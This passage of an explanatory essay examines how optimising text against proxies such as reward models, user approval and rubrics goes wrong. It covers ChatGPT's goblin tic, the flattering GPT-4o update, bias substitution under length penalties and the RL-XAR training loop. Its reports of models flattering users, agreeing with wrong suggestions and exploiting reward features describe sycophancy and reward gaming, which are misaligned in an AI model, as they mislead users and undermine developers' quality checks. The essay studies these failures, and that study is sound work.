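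These measures also react to style, so some of the measured change may come from rewording that leaves the argument intact. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns. These models are also well behind today's best. A writer can check whether an edit changed the argument by listing the draft's claims beforehand, asking someone who hasn't seen the list to write down the claims in the edited version, and comparing the two lists.

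### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete example of tracing a fault to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases caused little alarm.

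With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to puncture pretension. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. A trend picked up from the internet would presumably have spread more evenly.

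The investigators then compared answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

This explained the goblins in the Nerdy setting, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. Although the reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, OpenAI found that as the words became more common during training with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate them, so a tic rewarded in one round enters the training data for the next. The fine-tuning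 data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in its coding tool.

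The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong, because where the habit appeared, the scores and the course of training all point to it. The cleanest test would be to train the same model again without that reward, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. The investigation was easier than most because a program can count mentions of goblins.

### The flattery in GPT-4o

Flattery is much harder to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users far too readily. Lambert gives the example of a user who reported feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet" and got the reply that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

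OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the button data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the changes, so the evidence for the cause is weaker than in the goblin case.

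Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could have confirmed this. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

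The A/B test couldn't have served as a held-out measure, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the votes were now also part of the reward. We would expect a model trained to get more approval from users to do well on it. A better test would have used conversations in which the user was wrong and counted how often the model said so.

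OpenAI has since promised to include flattery in its evaluations and to block a release if testers' impressions are bad, even when the metrics look good. That seems sensible, but it is hard to judge how reliable those impressions are, because testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't give figures for those.

### Three explanations of AI prose

Many readers find AI prose tiresome, and there are at least three explanations.

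The most familiar explanation is that training pushes models towards typical text. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* lists several ways this could happen. Developers train for the preferences of an average user, which suppresses quirks because people disagree about what good writing is. Style competes with aims that are easier to measure. Writers of training examples are often paid by the item, which gives them a reason to avoid anything rich or complicated. Models also learn to avoid strong opinions, which would fit the neutral essays about money.

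*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compares the predictability of prose by models and professional writers. Sui gave 28 models the opening of a published story and had each write the next sentence. Sui then used the same model to score how surprising its own sentence and the published one were, by the usual measure, the negative logarithm of a text's probability. The published sentences typically scored two to four times as high. The gap was wider for models with instruction or reasoning training than for their base models. More surprising text tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point.

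A model assigns high probability to its own sentences, which exaggerates the raw gap. Sui therefore also used a measure that subtracts how likely the words would be without the preceding story, and the models' sentences were still more predictable from the context.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, offer an almost opposite explanation, that newer models write too densely. They looked for features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as long stacks of nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and lifeless subjects with verbs that usually need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"). All nine recent models they tested used more of these lifeless subjects and more rare word combinations than human writers did.

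Clark and colleagues tested whether the content required such wording by having software translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which usually produces a plainer sentence with the same meaning. Most of the difficult features became rarer. Translation simplifies any prose somewhat, but the text of older Llama models changed little, so this can't explain the whole effect. In the Olmo family, the effect was larger in the instruction-trained model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model.

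They suspect the cause is training on problems with checkable answers. That training rewards a correct result whether or not anyone could follow the wording, and a limit on how much text a model can handle favours short phrasings. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. It learned to prefer the shorter of two correct phrasings, for example by dropping an optional "that", and did the same in similar constructions it hadn't practised. Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, and only when nothing kept the model close to its starting point.

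The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that this happened in commercial models. Clark and colleagues counted features and did not test readers, so they didn't measure how much harder the prose is to understand. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Prose can be both predictable and full of rare phrases. Sui's measure uses a model's predictions based on the whole story so far, while Clark and colleagues compared word pairs with a large collection of human text. If a model consistently used odd phrases, its own predictions would match them even though they are rare in human writing. The two studies also covered different kinds of writing, and the models Clark and colleagues found most difficult are newer.

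The third explanation is repeated exposure. A mannerism that is harmless in one text becomes irritating when it appears in every text. If so, the sentences may be no worse than human ones, and readers are tired of them.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether writing quality has kept up. The researchers counted the phrase "rather than" in computational-linguistics papers and found about one use per 1,000 words in 2026, seven times the rate in 2019. Two of them then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing where each came from. One found 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3 percent of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses.

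Frequency explains part of the irritation. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 11.5 percent and the 2026 median of six uses, this is 52 percent. Even if the phrase were no worse than before, a paper that used it six times would annoy far more readers than one that used it once.

But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because both annotators saw the old and new uses in the same shuffled list, and the ones that annoyed them were almost always new. They may sometimes have guessed a sentence's date from its topic. In a later set, one annotator's reactions also varied with how writers used the phrase. That annotator disliked 52 percent of the uses in which writers qualified a claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", and only 9 percent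 of the others, but also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase during the study. The two annotators rarely objected to the same sentences. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both.

### "Not X but Y" as a test case

The best-known mannerism of AI prose is similar to "rather than". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", and traces it to a figure of speech that Cicero used and Quintilian described, in which speakers correct themselves. Boggia attributes its overuse mainly to RLHF, because raters like answers that sound confident, and partly to the amount of promotional writing on the web.

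Pressure to save words is unlikely to be the cause here, because it ought to make a model drop the denial and keep only the sentence after it, "It is a journey of transformation."

Boggia compared three sizes of Claude model with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human writers used it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less than people did, 1.3 times compared with 8.2. The other five genres showed no significant difference. A strict correction for seven comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007. The two results have p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, so Boggia calls them suggestive. The human speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, and tastes in oratory may have changed since. All the models had the same kind of later training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF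 from that of the web text.

Two further studies come closer to the cause. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined the Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" construction. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as a collection of human texts did. Of the 307 model uses the researchers classified, only 1.3 percent were wrong, but 52.8 percent were unneeded, either because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the text had already ruled it out. Among human uses, 33.3 percent were unneeded, though the sample contained only 33.

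Peng and colleagues also followed five families of open models through training. In all five, the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning. In the two families where they could check, it became more common again after preference training. In public preference data, the chosen answers contained it more often than the rejected ones, and several reward models favoured it even where it wasn't needed. These results support Boggia's suspicion that preference training is a cause, but they also suggest that supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier, contributes.

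The size of the effect is hard to explain this way. Ten of the twelve open models still used the construction less than the human writers did, so public training methods don't produce anything like the commercial models' rates. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the same problem with "rather than". They found that preference data and reward models favour the phrase, but when they had three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, write papers, it did not become more common after preference training. GPT-4o used the phrase no more often than human authors did in 2019, whereas GPT-6-sol, a much newer model, used it about 18 times as often as the 2019 papers whose titles and abstracts it was given. Something in recent commercial training seems to matter, but outsiders can't inspect that training.

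### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about when a mannerism appears and who minds it:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text | The habit is already common in the base model and in the text it learned from | The habit is rare until later training |
| Preference training | The habit grows when raters' choices favour it, and stops growing when they don't | The habit grows equally with either set of choices |
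| Compression | A penalty on length makes the habit more common, and readers find the text harder | The habit makes text longer |
| Repeated exposure | Readers mind the habit more after meeting it many times | Readers new to AI prose mind it just as much |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same mannerism, and different mannerisms can have different causes. The goblins came from a single reward, which none of them would have predicted.

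Peng and colleagues propose the experiment that would best isolate the effect of preference training. Developers would start several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts and the same amount of training. In some runs they would edit the preference pairs so that chosen answers no longer contained the construction more often than rejected ones, changing nothing else. They would repeat each run with different random starting points and count how often the construction appeared and how often the context called for it. A similar experiment could test compression in a larger model by training it on mathematics problems with and without a length penalty, then timing people as they read its explanations and answered questions about them.

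The effect of repeated exposure is easier to test because it doesn't require training a model. Researchers could take one passage containing a suspect phrase and randomly assign readers to see it either first or after twenty other passages with the same phrase. A third group would read it after twenty passages without the phrase, to check whether a long session alone makes people irritable. If 30 percent of readers objected to the passage at first sight and 50 percent after the repetitions, about 93 readers in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

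## Changing the target or easing the pressure

When a text has become more pleasing but less useful, the easiest remedy is to undo the last few rounds of optimisation. Correcting a particular fault in the proxy takes more work, and building a better proxy takes even more.

### Pushing less

The writer in the compound-interest example can rate sixteen drafts instead of a thousand, or stop revising after the fourth round. A developer can generate fewer candidates, end training early or limit the model's KL divergence from its starting version.

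The limit usually takes the form of a penalty on the reward. If β sets its size, the model that does best under it writes each text with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write the snowball explanation and one with a worked example, and the reward model scores the snowball explanation one point higher. With β at 2, training makes the snowball explanation 1.6 times as likely as the worked example. With β at 0.5, it becomes 7.4 times as likely. A larger penalty weakens this preference but can't reverse it, because β contains no information about which explanation is better.

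The limit still helps, because it caps how common a rare kind of text can become. If training raises the share of explanations without figures from p to q, the KL divergence must be at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the original model leaves out the figures once in 1,000 explanations. A KL limit of 0.1 allows that share to rise to about 4 percent, and a limit of 1.84 allows 36 percent. Best-of-16 also has a KL divergence of 1.84, but it is much safer here. It can pick an explanation without figures only if at least one of the sixteen has none, which happens 1.6 percent of the time. KL limits also restrict how often rare but unusually good explanations can appear, so a tight limit gives up some improvement. And because they restrict only how often bad texts appear, they offer little protection if a single one could do serious harm.

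Early stopping works only if developers can tell when to stop. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. Quality generally rose and then fell as they loosened the limit on KL divergence. Under looser limits, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the quality of the summaries, so a developer would need a held-out measure to choose when to stop.

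When there was a tighter limit on how much training could change a model, length explained more of the change. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features. A tight limit might therefore prevent some useful changes and still allow padding.

Stopping early also can't make a text better than the best version along the way, and 38 of the 100 people who read the best version of the loan article still failed the test.

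### Penalising a known fault

If the proxy rewards a measurable fault, the obvious remedy is to subtract points for it. Wordiness is a natural target because a program can count words. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tried an existing length correction for DPO and found that the corrected model still over-optimised, perhaps more than before.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a correction can fail. Unwanted features tend to correlate, so when a developer stops rewarding one, training may reinforce another more strongly. A writer who bans the snowball image because it displaces the arithmetic might end up with an equally soothing image of a growing tree.

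They define the possible outcomes by comparing two models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The first question is whether true quality rose. The second is whether the average level of any other unwanted feature changed:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
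| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Bias substitution covers the lower two cells on the right. The definition is rather broad, because it counts a fall as well as a rise in another unwanted feature.

A simplified case shows when substitution happens. Suppose the reward is a × length + b × confidence + w × quality, and only quality matters to readers. In the original model's texts, all three features follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are unrelated. Under a KL penalty of size β, training raises average confidence to (b + ρa)/β, because rewarding length also changes whatever correlates with length. Without the length term, average confidence is b/β. The same reasoning applies to quality, so removing the length term has these effects:

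change in average confidence = −ρa/β

change in true reward = −σaw/β

If longer texts tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and confidence rises. If longer texts also tend to be somewhat better, σ is positive and quality falls. For example, with a, w and β at 1, b at 0.5, ρ at −0.4 and σ at 0.3, the averages are:

| | Trained on the original reward | Trained without the length term |
|---|---|---|
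| Length | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A developer who checked only the length would think that the correction had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. This is because ρ and σ describe the texts of the model being trained, which may differ from those in the test set. The proof uses four starting models with the same reward, correction and test scores but four different outcomes. The remedy is to measure quality and the other features in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and using two or more different starting models.

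They also produced the effect in practice by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on a leading reward model's scores, minus a penalty for length. Going from no penalty to the largest one shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56 to 41 percent. Stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor flattery changed significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

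The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence about how it happened. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a shorter answer may leave less room to work towards the right fact. Still, a model short of space could plausibly drop its caveats first. For example, an article cut to 600 words can easily lose the condition "if you make no repayments".

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better quality after training but didn't track the other features needed to rule it out.

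### Biases that yield and biases that resist

Some biases are easier to remove than others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and tried to correct them from the inside. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the score. To find the part that represents length, the researchers gave each model correct answers to school mathematics problems in a concise and a wordy version. They subtracted the average list for the concise answers from the average for the wordy ones, which gave a direction, p, that they scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of any new answer's list, h, that lay along it:

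corrected h = h − (p · h)p

This needs no retraining and few examples, and it worked fairly well for three biases.

The oldest of the five models favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The correction reduced both biases. The models also penalised uncertainty. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The correction reduced this penalty and also a preference for answers in particular positions in a list, although the latter effect was clear in only three models.

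Flattery was hard to correct. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreeing with it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The correction couldn't reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. Agreeing with a correct user is a merit, so the direction that represents agreement also carries useful information.

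The other stubborn bias concerns style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models' writing, relative to the others. All five reward models scored some models' styles higher than others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual styles they reached 0.2 to 0.4, enough to account for 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how answers ranked. They argue that a simple correction is unlikely to work because style is closely tied to content. This matters a good deal for prose, because a developer can't remove the style and score only the content.

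Even the easier corrections need to be tested under optimisation. On a general benchmark, removing the length direction lowered the reward models' average accuracy from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Lamparth and colleagues retested the method by using the corrected scores to pick the best of many answers. Results improved with four of the five reward models and got worse with the fifth.

An older length correction did worse in the same test. Across a collection of answers, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to a single request, and after the correction the four newer reward models favoured short answers within each request. In three of them, the length bias was stronger than before.

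### Learning from professional edits

Subtracting faults one at a time only works for faults someone has noticed. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tried to build a better scorer from the changes that professional writers make. They used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, each with about eight expert edits and a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

An edit carries more information than an ordinary vote between two chatbot answers, which may differ in a dozen ways and both be bad. An edited paragraph differs from the original only where an expert thought it needed to. The researchers trained a fairly small model to identify the edited version and predict the scores.

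They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five collections of paired texts. Its average accuracy was 74.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for GPT-4o, which often preferred machine writing to human writing. That average overstates how well the scorer judges prose, because one collection pairs human texts with machine texts. The scorer was right 99.8 percent of the time on that collection, but so was a commercial detector of AI writing. It averaged 67.9 percent on the other four collections. It was at chance on votes from the public LMArena website, possibly because the votes are noisy.

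The more useful test involved new writing. A model trained on the experts' edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy by two language models. The scorer discarded any revision it rated below the draft and picked the highest-rated one. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the chosen one, but did not score each separately. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best, so most of the gain came from choosing among the revisions.

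Experts were also more likely to agree with the scorer when the gap between two versions was larger. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring version only 55 percent of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80 percent of the time when the gap was more than three points. A writer could reasonably use such a scorer to reject weak revisions, while ignoring small differences in score.

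However, picking the best of 20 applies only light optimisation pressure. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a writing model against the scorer, so their result can't show how much optimisation it could take before it stopped being reliable. They also say the improved texts are still far from expert quality.

### The RL-XAR loop

Experts' edits are expensive. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a reward from good published writing, which is plentiful, without collecting new judgements. The method is called RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a text.

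They first showed why the usual judges were unsuitable. They removed a section from a good academic paper, had a leading model write a replacement of similar length, and asked a model judge which section was better. The judge picked the machine's section over the published one in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on the models. A judge using a rubric that a model had written in the ordinary way picked the machine's section every time. Training a writing model on either judge would have moved it further from the published sections.

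The loop works as follows:

1. Collect expert texts and split each into a context and a continuation, such as a paper and its missing introduction.
2. Have the current writing model produce its own continuation from the same context.
3. Have a second model write a rubric for each context, following a general instruction, and have a judge score both continuations with it. The gap is the expert's score minus the writing model's.
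4. Show another model the instruction, the gap and the cases that went wrong, and ask it to revise the instruction so that the gap widens "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". Repeat this several times and keep the best instruction.
5. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning, with the rubric scores as the reward.
6. Return to the second step with the improved writing model, and stop when new rubrics no longer find a gap.

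In a small trial with academic papers, the fourth step changed the gap from −4.2 points to +2.76 on papers not used in the process. The early rubrics were checklists of a paper's contents, which rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. Later rubrics rewarded selecting material and writing concisely.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on three kinds of writing. A different model from the one used in training scored the results, on a scale where the expert text gets 10:

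| Kind of writing | Before training | After RL-XAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The researchers also compared texts blind, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories, where the untrained model wrote similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". The margins are large, but there were very few comparisons, and the judges had invented the method. The blind comparisons also didn't include the experts, or the leading models that the trained model beat on the rubrics.

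The gain on Wikipedia articles was much smaller. Li and colleagues think this was because the judge used in training was too weak. When they tried an even weaker judge on stories and Wikipedia articles, it ranked the machine's text above the expert's despite the improved rubrics.

The first round of training on academic papers also produced something like bias substitution. The model's score rose from 8.1 to 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, which it was trained on, but fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on the second set. A second round of training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4. Because of this substitution, the table gives each model's lowest score across three sets of rubrics for academic papers. Even this comparison favours the trained model, since it had been trained on two of those sets.

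The rubrics also failed to detect a change in sentence length. The expert stories averaged 17 words per sentence and the untrained model's averaged 13, but the trained model's averaged 27. The researchers added a small program that rewarded the model for matching the experts' sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features. The average fell to about 20 while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the judge's scores had not reflected a change that many readers would notice.

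### Whether expert text is itself a proxy

Closing the gap to expert text is also a proxy, though probably a better one than pleasing raters. The best evidence comes from a comparison of published papers that the researchers had graded as low, medium or high in writing quality. On the learned rubrics, the human text outscored GPT-5.6's by 0.37 points in the low group, 0.95 in the medium group and 1.39 in the high group. The rubrics therefore seem to detect differences in quality among human writers, as well as signs that a machine wrote the text.

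But the loop ends when the judge finds no gap, which could mean either that the model writes as well as the experts or that the judge can't detect the remaining difference. Several machine-written texts scored above 10 on individual sets of rubrics. If those scores were right, the models would have surpassed the published authors, but more likely the rubrics left something out.

The choice of experts also builds in a judgement about quality. Li and colleagues took their stories from public-domain books by prize-winning authors, and a style that suits a continuation of an old novel may not suit a new novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues made the judgement explicit in a later version of their scorer, when they gave a score of 10 to every added paragraph by an award-winning author. That may be a sensible starting point, but it gives the same score to any weak paragraphs those authors wrote.

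For the loan article, measuring how close a model's text is to expert text would be a poor substitute for the arithmetic test. A model could learn to write like the best financial journalists without anyone finding out whether those journalists' readers can work out what a loan costs. Comparison with expert text is most useful where no direct test exists, as with fiction. Even then, readers who took no part in building the reward need to judge the model's writing.

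### Habits for a human writer

A person writing alone can use the same remedies. Four habits seem sensible, but no direct trial has shown that any of them improves a writer's work.

The first is to list the claims in plain sentences before polishing, then check the finished draft against them. The case for this rests mainly on reasoning, though the machine edits that Abdulhai and colleagues studied show how easily a fluent revision can reverse a claim.

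Testing readers on the content has the most support. In the lecture experiments, students' sense of how much they had learned was often a poor guide to their test scores, so a writer can't rely on readers' impressions. A small test can catch a common fault. If 30 percent of readers misunderstand a passage in the same way, a group of five will include at least one of them 83 percent of the time. Five readers are too few, though, to show that one draft is better than another.

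Indirect evidence supports rereading after a delay. McGuinness and colleagues found that writers' extra enthusiasm for their "aha" ideas had mostly faded after six months, which suggests that a later reading would be less swayed by that excitement. But most deadlines don't allow a six-month wait, and the study didn't test whether a night or a week is enough.

The last habit is to keep one critic whose approval the writer doesn't seek. This critic works like a held-out measure, and should report what the draft claims and where it lost them, but not whether they liked it. If the writer starts adding things because the critic enjoys them, the writer needs a new critic. The support for this habit is thin, consisting of an analogy with model training and one person's story of trying to earn a mentor's finger snaps.

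### Repairing the loan article

The writer should first go back to the fourth version of the loan article, which takes no extra work and will probably recover most of the 15 points that the pass rate lost in later rounds.

The next step is to look at the wrong answers. If most of the readers who failed had ignored compounding, the article needs to show how the debt grows, which banning the snowball image wouldn't do. At 2% a month, £1,000 becomes £1,020 after one month and £1,040.40 after two, because the second month's interest also applies to the first £20. Multiplying by 1.02 for each of the 24 months gives about £1,608. The writer can then give readers a second loan to work out, with the answer below it, because the lesson that Ambuehl and colleagues studied improved decisions only when it included practice and feedback.

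No revision may remove these passages or the warning that the figures assume no repayments. The writer can polish the rest for how it sounds, and use satisfaction ratings to choose between drafts that teach equally well.

Finally, the writer tests the fourth version and the repaired one on separate groups of 200 new readers, using questions about new loans. Suppose 60 percent pass after reading the fourth version and 74 percent after reading the repaired one, with average satisfaction of 5.4 and 5.2 respectively. The 14-point difference in pass rates is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The writer should publish the repaired version, even though readers liked it slightly less.
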